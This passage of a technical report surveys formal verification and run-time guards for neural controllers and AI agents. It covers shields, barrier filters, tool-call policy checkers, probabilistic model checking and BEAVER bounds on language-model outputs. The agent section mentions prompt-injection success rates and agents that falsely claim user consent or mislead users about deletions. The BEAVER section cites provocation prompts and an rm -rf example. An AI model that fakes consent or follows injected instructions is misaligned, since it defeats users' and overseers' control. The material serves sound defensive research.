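Every row of the table requires a plant model, and a proof covers only the behaviour in that model. Even small modelling choices can reverse a verdict. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved the requirement for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves continuously. Immrax treated the network's output as changing continuously and found a violation. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had noted this disagreement a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Akinwande and colleagues, who advance the pendulum in straight-line steps, also list the requirement as false. All these verdicts can be correct because they concern three different systems.

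Straight-line steps, known as Euler steps, also caused errors in the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used. Up to 181 of the simulated crashes happened even though the car braked as hard as it could, which the proof shows is enough to avoid a collision. These crashes disappeared with smaller steps. They also found that the simulator's default "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would receive a new target of 15 and speed up. A proof that assumed real braking would not have applied to a controller that used this command.

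*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) checked cruise-control software for three vehicle configurations with different delays, sensors and actuators. For each one, the method computes a safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the car safe whatever the car in front does within given limits. It then checks that the software's command never takes the car out of the set in one step. Although the tool is a bounded model checker, the result covers unlimited time because the safe set is an invariant.

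Nenchev checks a neural controller with 30 hidden units in three stages: testing the software on selected states, running the bounded model checker on the code with a simplified network in place of the original, and giving the original network to a dedicated verifier. Newcomb and Ochoa mention only the bounded check of the simplified network. That check is meant to find faults in the surrounding code, such as overflows and pointer errors, and by itself would show little about the real controller.

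The neural controller passed for the one configuration that updates every 0.1 seconds and failed for the two that update every 0.2 seconds. A conventional controller passed for two of the three. A controller that is safe in one car can therefore be unsafe in another with slower hardware. The check took about half an hour per vehicle.

Nenchev warns that the model may not describe everything a real vehicle does, and recommends using the check alongside real driving data. The model assumes flat ground and small, bounded disturbances. Its most important assumption is probably that the front car never brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. Real cars can brake several times harder in an emergency, and the proof does not cover runs in which the front car does.

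## Shields and monitors that guard a network at run time

Prebet and colleagues trained two car-following networks, and neither stayed inside the proved envelope. Developers can then train another network, or they can leave the network unverified and add a guard, a small program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that falls outside the envelope. Only the guard then needs a proof, so the network can be of any size.

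Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The guard forbids any action that would leave the car too little distance to stop from its new speed. The table applies this rule to a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 48 metres from the obstacle, whose network picks a new acceleration every half second.

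| Proposed action | Speed after 0.5 s | Room left | Room needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m/s | 37.75 m | 44.1 m | Forbidden |
| Hold the speed | 20 m/s | 38 m | 40 m | Forbidden |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 19.5 m/s | 38.125 m | 38.025 m | Allowed |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 17.5 m/s | 38.625 m | 30.625 m | Allowed |

Holding the speed would leave the car 38 metres from the obstacle, where even full braking could not stop it in time, and it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. So the guard has to step in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

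### Why the whole system is safe

The guarantee depends on a set S of states, which in this example contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves enough room to stop. The system never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the network outputs, if these conditions hold:

- **Start:** the system starts in S, and S contains no unsafe state.
- **Model:** the guard has the correct current state, and the real next state is always one that the model allows.
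- **Soundness:** the guard sits between the network and the controls, and lets an action through only if every next state that the model allows is in S.
- **Availability:** from every state in S, at least one action passes that test.

The proof works like the one for inductive invariants. If the system is in S, availability ensures that the guard has an action to send, and the soundness and model conditions ensure that the next state is also in S.

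However, the requirement on the network is weaker. Every action an unguarded network takes must keep the system in S, but with a guard only one such action has to exist, and the guard ensures that the system takes it or another that passes. In the braking example, full braking is always available. The car starts with 48 − 40 = 8 metres more room than it needs, and after half a second of full braking it still has 38.625 − 30.625 = 8 metres more.

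The theorem guarantees only safety. A guard that keeps the car parked meets that guarantee, so a useful guard should also interfere as little as possible.

### Computing a shield

A formula describes S for the car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how a program can compute S when the system has finitely many states and no convenient formula. The resulting guard, called a shield, is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and would otherwise try unsafe actions.

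One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, and after each change the valve has to stay put for at least three seconds. The synthesis works like this:

1. Write the specification as a finite automaton that enters an error state when a run breaks a rule.
2. Model the environment as another automaton, which must allow everything the real environment might do. Here the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open.
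3. Combine the two into a game. At each turn the environment picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the shield's side picks an action.
4. Find the winning region, the states from which the shield's side can avoid an error forever. Start with all the error-free states. Remove any state where some move by the environment leaves no action that leads back into the remaining set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
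5. At run time, allow only actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the highest safe level is 99. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because once the valve closes, water could flow out for three seconds before it can reopen. A check that looked only one second ahead would miss both limits.

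A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a trained network that wasn't designed for shielding. The shield has to stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid the actions that the shield was correcting.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. If the real environment does something the model excludes, their construction counts the game as won, because no strategy can plan for behaviour outside the model. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if, for example, a burst pipe drains the tank at 3 litres per second.

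The amount of computation depends on the model and the specification, not on the learner's size. But models grow quickly when several agents share a space. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method by Xiao and colleagues (2023) that gives each agent its own small shield. When two agents get in each other's way and their separate shields would block both, the shields merge into one that can coordinate the agents. The merged shield splits again once the agents move apart.

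### Switching to a backup

Aerospace engineers usually build the guard from three parts: a monitor that watches the main controller, a backup controller simple enough to trust, and decision logic that chooses between the two controllers. They call this run-time assurance. The main controller can be anything that is hard to verify, including a person. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, guards a pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

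*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers this architecture the most likely near-term way to certify neural controllers. The standards body ASTM has published recommendations for it. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from Collins Aerospace, explains that ordinary certification does not work for a network because certifiers expect engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which a network's code does not allow. With run-time assurance, the network "may still contain surprises", but the architecture is supposed to stop them from affecting safety.

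Cofer and colleagues (2022) applied the design to a network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, a run-time monitor evaluates each flight plan from the network, and the decision logic selects a backup plan when the safety rules require it. The engineers wrote those rules as a table, then generated the decision code from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness after each step. They also modelled the architecture and used AGREE, an SMT-based tool, to check it against safety properties. AGREE uses contracts that specify what each part must output when its inputs meet certain conditions.

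These proofs do not cover the network, because the design is meant to make that unnecessary. They also do not show that the table contains every rule the aircraft needs, or that the reported positions of other aircraft are right.

### Barrier filters

A switch to the backup can be abrupt. In the braking example, a network that wants to hold its speed would suddenly get full braking, although 1 metre per second squared is enough. A barrier filter picks the safe action closest to the one the network proposed. It uses a score h that is zero or positive throughout S (the opposite sign from the barrier functions described earlier) and requires

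dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that limits how fast the score may fall. As h approaches zero the limit tightens, and at h = 0 the score may not fall at all. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes such filters for laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest permitted command.

For the car, the spare room is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the car's speed. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5), where a is the acceleration. With 8 metres to spare at 20 metres per second, the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more if γ = 1, and at 1 metre per second squared or more if γ = 2. If γ = 2.5, the car may hold its speed for the moment, because the filter will require braking an instant later.

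The filter's guarantee assumes continuous observation and control. If the filter runs only every half second, a car that holds its speed until the next update ends up with 38 metres of room when it needs 40. *Safe-SDL* warns of the same problem with laboratory equipment, where robots receive separate commands and take time to carry them out.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16. Computing S in advance for an aircraft is very hard, so their guard computes it during flight. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state and checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits and end in a region assumed to be safe. The guard then blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is close to zero well inside the safe set and reaches 100% at the set's edge.

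During five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, and in the altitude test the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to a delay in the aircraft's actuators. Their model includes a simpler delay that never overshoots, so the modelled aircraft could not have exceeded the limit. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. The small excess did no harm, but it shows that a proved limit can fail when the real system does not quite match its model.

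### A proved guard behind an unproved detector

The guards described so far assume that the current state is known. A real car must estimate its distance from an obstacle using cameras or other sensors, often with a neural network. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a guard for a learner that receives images. An object detector turns each image into the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor derived from a KeYmaera X proof uses those positions to check each proposed action. If an action fails the check, the system replaces it with one drawn at random from the actions that pass, so the guarantee still holds.

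One study compared guarded and ordinary training on four simple simulated tasks. The learner took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task without the guard and none with it. The guard reduced the reward at most slightly, and on a cruise-control task it raised the final reward from 529 to 967.

The theorem behind these results assumes that the detector places every object within a distance ε of its true position. In the one-dimensional example, the monitor allows for that error by subtracting ε from the measured distance before applying the braking rule from the start of this section. If the car is 48 metres from the obstacle but the detector reports 52, a monitor with ε = 4 uses 48 metres and correctly forbids the car from holding its speed. With ε = 0, the monitor would calculate that 42 metres will remain after half a second and allow the car to hold its speed, and the car could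 then no longer stop in time. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, no reasonable ε helps. The monitor then permits full acceleration, and its proof is still correct because it assumes that the detector locates every object.

Hunt and colleagues did not prove the assumption about the detector. They trained it on images made by pasting a picture of each object onto a background, and the test tasks had similarly simple graphics. They call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", which seems too generous for a camera on a road, where glare, rain or an unusual vehicle can cause errors of any size. Like other image classifiers, the detector also lacks an exact specification to verify. The zeros in their results are good evidence that the detector worked on these four tasks, but the system's safety in a new environment is only as certain as the detector's accuracy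 there.

### Monitors that only warn

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is one response to unreliable perception. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one by Cheng (2021) that records which patterns of neuron activity occur on the training data. If it raises a warning during operation, the training data provably contained no similar input. But the absence of a warning does not mean that the network's output is right, and the basic version can raise many false alarms on the road. The proof establishes what a warning means but not what happens to the car, which depends on whoever receives the warning.

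Run-time verification means checking a running system against a formal specification. Some monitors enforce the specification, and others only report violations. Commercial aircraft have a collision-avoidance system that warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre, which they may carry out late or not at all. The F-16's ground-avoidance system flies the manoeuvre itself. Only an enforcing monitor can satisfy the theorem above, which requires that no unsafe action reach the controls.

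Warnings can still help when there is time to act on them. Guissouma and colleagues (2023), also covered in the review, run new versions of a vehicle's network alongside the active one without giving them control. Monitors check all the versions, and a new one replaces the active one only after it has been safer or more robust in these comparisons.

A monitor that can only block actions can enforce "the tank never overflows" but not "the car eventually arrives", because blocking actions cannot make a car arrive. The monitor must also recognise trouble early enough to prevent it. If it reacts only when the tank overflows, it may detect violations with perfect accuracy, but it cannot prevent them.

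### Rule checks on the tool calls of AI agents

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, structured requests such as "refund order 512" that other software carries out. Nobody can verify the model, but a program can check each call before it takes effect. The conditions of the safety theorem are often easier to meet for such an agent than for a car, because the relevant state may be a database that the program can read exactly, and refusing a call is usually safe.

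*NOMOS* (2026) gives typical rules: the agent may send money only to known parties, may not change basic-economy bookings, and needs explicit confirmation before a destructive action. Its guard takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims, so an agent can't satisfy the confirmation rule by wrongly reporting that the user agreed. Each check takes microseconds and calls no language model.

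*LEANGUARD* (2026) comes closest to the proved guards of this section. Its policies are written in the proof language Lean and can refer to earlier events. A proof shows that the checking procedure matches the policy's formal meaning. In tests with five models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents made none. On another benchmark, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections (malicious instructions given to the agent) from 57.9% to 5.9%. Because the guard blocks every forbidden call, the remaining successful attacks presumably used calls that the policy permits.

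If a guard blocks a step, the agent can get stuck halfway through a task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan and verify it before the first call, and the plan helps the agent recover if the guard later blocks a step. The paper reports no policy violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that even small checks in ordinary Python can raise task success, because they stop the agent from silently corrupting a database in a way it could not undo.

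Rules that check one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. An agent might read a confidential file and pass the contents to another agent, which emails them to a stranger. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handles such cases by tracking where information came from, even across agents. This works only if the system records the right events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that what the system records matters as much as what the rule language can express.

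*Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from uploading any file that it copied from any server on a list and has not rewritten since. A program can check this rule if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. But if the agent has a general command line, each event is a string of text, and there are countless ways to copy a file, so the program can only approximate the rule.

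Other intentions have no exact rule at all:

| Intention | What a program can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only legitimate bills | The recipient is on a stored list | A listed supplier sends a fraudulent bill |
| Delete only with consent | The user typed a confirmation | The agent misled the user about what it would delete |
| Keep a file confidential | The agent does not upload the file or a copy | The agent describes its contents in a message |

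Some published guards fill such gaps by using another language model to judge whether a message is honest or a bill looks genuine. The logic around that judgement may be exact, but the result is only as reliable as the judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reserves "certified" for enforcement relative to fixed judgements, or for a bound on risk under stated assumptions about chance, and says that neither amounts to "universal semantic safety".

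The written policy also has to be turned into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) uses a language model for this, and its rules covered substantially more of the original text than earlier hand-written ones. A deterministic program then enforces the rules, including any that were mistranslated.

### The NIST proof about fixed guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof establishes much less than NIST claimed. The claim would be a serious problem if it applied to every guard in this section.

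The version of the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concerns a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about them. The theorem is that there is always some true statement the checker cannot verify. The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. If the checker could verify such a statement, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then output that x. The program must contain n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n. Since it outputs x, it contradicts the verified statement.

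This is a version of a known result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and the core argument is sound if the checker never accepts a false statement. But the statement that the checker cannot confirm is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails block it. In the proof, x is a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy therefore does not follow.

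The theorem also has a simple counterexample, a chatbot that accepts ten approved questions and rejects everything else. Its set of guardrails is finite, and no prompt gets past them. This chatbot is nearly useless, but the proof does not assume that the chatbot is useful. A second version of the theorem covers systems with a maximum prompt length. A complete list of forbidden prompts for these systems would be finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although it would be far too large to build.

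The practical advice in the announcement is still good. NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The better reason to do this is the evidence, which Vassilev also cites, that filters that have to interpret human language keep failing. This evidence includes a large public competition in which most single attacks on AI agents failed, but attackers who kept trying almost always succeeded.

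A guard on actions can check what an agent proposes to do without interpreting the prompt. An attacker may well find words that make the agent propose a payment to any account, but a guard that compares the account number with a stored list will block every payment to an account not on it. The attacker then has to get an account onto the list or profit from a payment to one already there.

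## Proven bounds on a probability

A guard can keep a system safe only if some action always leads back into the safe set. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, the strength of a gust of wind may have no firm upper limit, and a language model that picks its words at random may give almost any answer. An engineer can then at best prove a limit on the probability of failure. The proof need not involve chance, just as we can calculate that two dice total 12 with probability 1/36 without throwing them. But it requires the probabilities of the random events as assumptions.

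### Model checking a trained policy

A Markov decision process describes a system in which an agent chooses actions whose results depend on chance. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in reinforcement learning it is often a neural network. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the system becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to other states with known probabilities. If the policy chooses actions at random, the chain's probabilities combine those of the policy and the decision process, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains.

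Suppose a drone is flying, landed or crashed, and while it is flying the policy chooses between two speeds at every step.

| Action | Still flying | Landed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

Let p be the probability of eventually crashing from a given state. If the trained policy always flies fast, then

- p(crashed) = 1
- p(landed) = 0
- p(flying) = 0.90 p(flying) + 0.09 p(landed) + 0.01 p(crashed)

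These linear equations give p(flying) = 0.01/0.10 = 10%. A policy that always flies slowly crashes with probability 0.001/0.05 = 2%. One that tosses a coin at each step to choose between fast and slow crashes with probability 0.0055/0.075, or 7.3%. This is above 6%, the midpoint between 2% and 10%, because a flight is more likely to end during a fast step than a slow one.

A chain with a million states gives a million such equations. Engineers usually describe the system in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and can solve the equations with PRISM or a newer tool called Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a decision process, a trained policy and a formula such as "the probability of ever crashing is at most 5%", and uses Storm to check whether the formula holds. The difficulty depends much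 more on the number of states than on the size of the network, because building the chain only requires running the network once in each state the system can reach. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states, although Storm can explore just the relevant part of a chain, as *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes. Statistical model checking avoids the equations by sampling runs, but gives only a statistical bound.

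Programs often solve large systems of equations by repeated substitution, which can give a wrong answer if it stops too early. For the fast policy, a program would start with p(flying) = 0 and repeatedly replace it with 0.9 p(flying) + 0.01. If it stops once a step changes the value by less than 0.001, it returns 9.1%, but the correct value is 10%. A sound program can run a second sequence that starts at 1 and approaches the answer from above, then return both values as an interval.

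A solver cannot correct a wrong model. If the fast action actually crashes the drone with probability 0.02 per step and lands it with probability 0.09, the true probability of a crash is about 18%, and the proof of 10% holds only for the model.

### Branch and bound on a probability

A network with continuous inputs has no finite list of states, but a verifier can divide its inputs into regions. Ordinary branch and bound discards a region once it has settled it. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also add up the probabilities of the settled regions:

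1. Start with the whole input set, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the undecided regions with the largest probability and compute linear bounds on the network's output there.
3. If the property holds throughout a region, add the region's probability to the lower bound. If the property fails throughout, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split the regions that remain undecided, and repeat until the two bounds are close enough.

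Suppose the inputs to the two-input network from the start of this report are uniform over the square, and we want to bound the probability that y ≤ 1. We split the half with x₁ ≤ 0 into two large boxes and the other half into eight small ones, each with probability 1/16. Linear bounds prove that y ≤ 1 in both large boxes, which together have probability 1/2. In four of the small boxes, they prove that y ≥ 1, and y equals 1 only on a set of probability zero, so these boxes contribute nothing. The bounds are too loose to decide the other four. The probability is therefore between 50% and 75%, and its true value is 68.75%.

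Input splitting could not prove y ≤ 2 because a box at the corner stayed undecided. That box matters much less when bounding a probability, because its own probability shrinks towards zero as the splitting continues.

The number of boxes is a bigger problem. Most undecided boxes lie along the boundary between good and bad inputs. Halving their width roughly halves their total probability, but with d inputs it also multiplies their number by about 2ᵈ⁻¹. That factor is 16 for five inputs and 128 for eight.

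Boetius and colleagues tested the method on three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, bounding how often each network violates a standard safety property when its inputs are uniformly distributed. Another team computed the exact rates with an older tool on faster hardware.

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
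| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

A user can stop branch and bound at any time and still have valid bounds. However, a million random inputs would estimate the first rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a network this small can process them in seconds. An hour of branch and bound gives a wider interval than this quick sample, but that interval is certain to contain the true rate, whereas a sampled interval has a probability α of missing it. Neither method gives the probability of a failure in flight, because real encounters are not uniformly distributed.

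The same bounds can prove fairness properties, for example that a network approves loans for women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. On a benchmark built from US census data, the method settled such questions for up to seven input variables in under 30 minutes, but ran out of time at eight. Verifying networks of up to 10,000 neurons took hardly longer than verifying small ones. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not account for rounding errors, so the proofs hold only for exact arithmetic.

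Random sampling can speed up the search without weakening the result. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then split the input space along it. They still have to prove each region safe or unsafe using linear bounds, so an unlucky sample leads to a poor split and more work but cannot make the final probability bound false.

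Wang and Tsiotras (2025) use sampling differently in *BaB-prob*. Their method splits on whether ReLUs are on or off, which works much better when there are many inputs. With two minutes per query, it settled 99.8% of the queries about 30-input sentence classifiers, compared with 41.5% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it settled only about 48%, compared with 92%. ReLU splits also produce slanted regions instead of boxes, and the probability of a slanted region is hard to compute. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound and complete, but they estimated these probabilities by sampling in the experiments, so the published verdicts are statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

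### Supermartingale certificates

A drone's real position and speed take infinitely many values, so nobody can write an equation for every state. A certificate replaces the equations with an inequality. Let V be a function of the state that is never negative, and suppose its average value after the next step is never above its current value:

E[V(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ] ≤ V(Xₜ)

The values V(X₀), V(X₁), … then form a supermartingale, and for every λ > 0

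P(V(Xₜ) ≥ λ at some step t) ≤ V(X₀)/λ

A gambler's money behaves this way in a game that never favours the gambler. Someone who starts with 1 coin and plans to leave with 20 has at most a 1/20 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would mean taking home more than 1 coin on average.

For the drone on the fast policy, V can be 1 after a crash, 0 after a landing and v during flight. The condition becomes 0.9v + 0.01 ≤ v, which holds for every v of at least 0.1. Setting v = 0.15 proves that the drone crashes with probability at most 15%, and v = 0.1 lowers the bound to 10%, the exact probability. A valid certificate can therefore overestimate the crash probability, which makes it easier to find than an exact solution.

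The same reasoning works for continuous states. Suppose a network steers a car so that its offset x from the lane centre becomes x' = 0.5x + w at the next step, where w is a random gust with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The car starts with |x| ≤ 1, its goal is |x| ≤ 0.4, and |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. With V(x) = x², the average next value of V is 0.25x² + 0.09, which is less than x² everywhere outside the goal. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 9 in the unsafe states, so the car becomes unsafe before reaching the goal with probability at most 1/9. Until the car reaches the goal, V falls by at least 0.03 per step on average, so the car eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. The probability that it does so without first becoming unsafe is at least 8/9.

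This bound is very loose if the gusts follow a normal distribution, for which the true failure probability is far below one in a billion. The proof used only the mean and standard deviation of the gusts, so it also covers distributions in which extreme gusts are much more likely. With a better V, we could prove a smaller bound. But we can't use any V to prove that the car stays in its lane forever if normally distributed gusts never stop, because a large enough gust will eventually come.

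*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) applies this theory to learned controllers that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks as certificates for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Its bound has the same form, a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β, where β is 9 in the car example. As with barrier functions, training on samples must be followed by a proof, which *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) obtains from interval bounds. The proof is easier in one respect in continuous time, because the average rate of change of V depends only on V's first and second derivatives, so the verifier doesn't have to average over every possible disturbance.

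### BEAVER: bounds on a language model's responses

A language model writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The writing process is a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible responses of 32 tokens, so no model checker can list them.

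Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore only the most probable part of this tree. Their work first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it. The user supplies a prompt and an oracle, a deterministic program that judges whether a complete response is acceptable. BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved text. If the text is unfinished, one forward pass adds all its continuations to the tree, and if it is complete, the oracle judges it. At every moment the total probability of 1 divides into three masses:

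- satisfying responses, which the oracle has accepted
- violating responses, which it has rejected
- unresolved texts, which may lead to either

The lower bound on the probability of an acceptable response is the satisfying mass, and the upper bound adds the unresolved mass. If the satisfying mass is 0.6, the violating mass 0.3 and the unresolved mass 0.1, the probability lies in [0.6, 0.7]. The bounds hold because every possible response either has already been judged or continues an unresolved text. The lower bound counts none of those continuations as acceptable, and the upper bound counts all of them.

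Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that answers a request to list all files with a shell command. The oracle rejects any response containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. After eight forward passes the tree looks like this:

| Status | Responses | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | `ls -la` (0.30), `ls` (0.18), `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 |
| Violating | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 |
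| Unresolved | Everything else, each with a probability below 0.08 | 0.33 |

The bounds are therefore 0.58 and 0.91. BEAVER can also reject a text as soon as `rm` appears, because nothing the model writes afterward can make the response acceptable. This saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text per forward pass can resolve everything above a chosen probability ε in fewer passes than picking the most probable text first. To save memory, BEAVER also drops very unlikely continuations, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid.

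The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks: revealing email addresses from the leaked Enron archive, writing insecure C or C++ code, and continuing a sentence in a toxic way. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts that wrap a request in instructions designed to provoke a violation. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. The table adds up the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 verdicts per task. The last two columns compare BEAVER with a sampling verifier under the same limit on forward passes.

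| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky verdicts, relative to sampling | Forward passes, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | About the same | 13 times fewer |
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many | 1.5 times fewer |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many | 4.4 times fewer |

The figure of 7.6 compares two verifiers that both give proven bounds, so it doesn't show that proof outperforms statistical testing. The sampling verifier draws responses at random and adds up the exact probability of each distinct one. It does badly on toxicity because a model can be toxic in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. An ordinary statistical test only has to count violations. For Gemma-3-12B, at least 68% of the probability mass was toxic on average. If the true rate were 10% or lower, seven toxic responses in a sample of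 ten would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. Ten samples take at most 320 forward passes, whereas BEAVER used 595 per prompt on this model. For prompts this bad, a statistical test would take less computation but carry a small chance of error.

### Limits of the BEAVER guarantee

Each result applies to only one prompt, because changing a single word changes the tree, and the old bounds don't apply to the new tree. "Safe" is also a weak label in these experiments, since a prompt labeled safe may still produce a violation one time in ten.

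BEAVER's oracles give repeatable answers, but its proofs bound the probability of what the oracles detect, which may differ from the probability of harm. For toxicity, the oracle is Detoxify, a trained classifier, and BEAVER counts every toxic response that Detoxify misses as satisfying the constraint. The email oracle checks only for 3,294 known addresses.

Long responses leave much of the probability mass unresolved. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 66-token text has a probability of about 0.001, which was the tolerance ε for code and toxicity. Longer responses then stay unresolved unless the oracle can reject them early. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens and treated a response that reached the cap as complete. Even so, 694 of the 1,500 verdicts on code remained undecided. In a test on one model, making the tolerance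 ten times smaller took five to seven times as many forward passes.

The method therefore suits failures that make up a noticeable share of responses. For very rare failures, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026) search the tree for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. A learned direction in the model's internal activity guides the search, and a poor direction makes the bound less useful but still valid. For a request to name software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, they proved that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives a harmful answer with a probability of at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. Random sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer and put the probability below 9.2% with 95% confidence. A lower bound can prove that a failure is possible but not that it is rare, so the true probability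 could lie almost anywhere between these limits.

BEAVER's bounds also depend on the probabilities that the model's software reports. The algorithm makes no random draws, and Wadhwa and colleagues call it deterministic. But when they repeated the same run on one model, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed, which they attribute to small variations in the reported probabilities. The theorem is correct for whatever probabilities BEAVER receives, but it does not cover errors in them, and a verdict close to the threshold may not be reproducible.

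### Adding a sampling layer over prompts

A developer who releases a model wants to know how it behaves on more than 300 prompts, so Wadhwa and colleagues treat their prompts as a random sample from a larger distribution, using 4,096 to 10,000 prompts per task. They count how many prompts BEAVER certifies as risky and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

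For toxicity, BEAVER certified 281 of 300 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of prompts in the distribution are risky for that model. The equivalent lower bound for Qwen3-4B is 14%. On the email task, the bound is at least 42% for every model.

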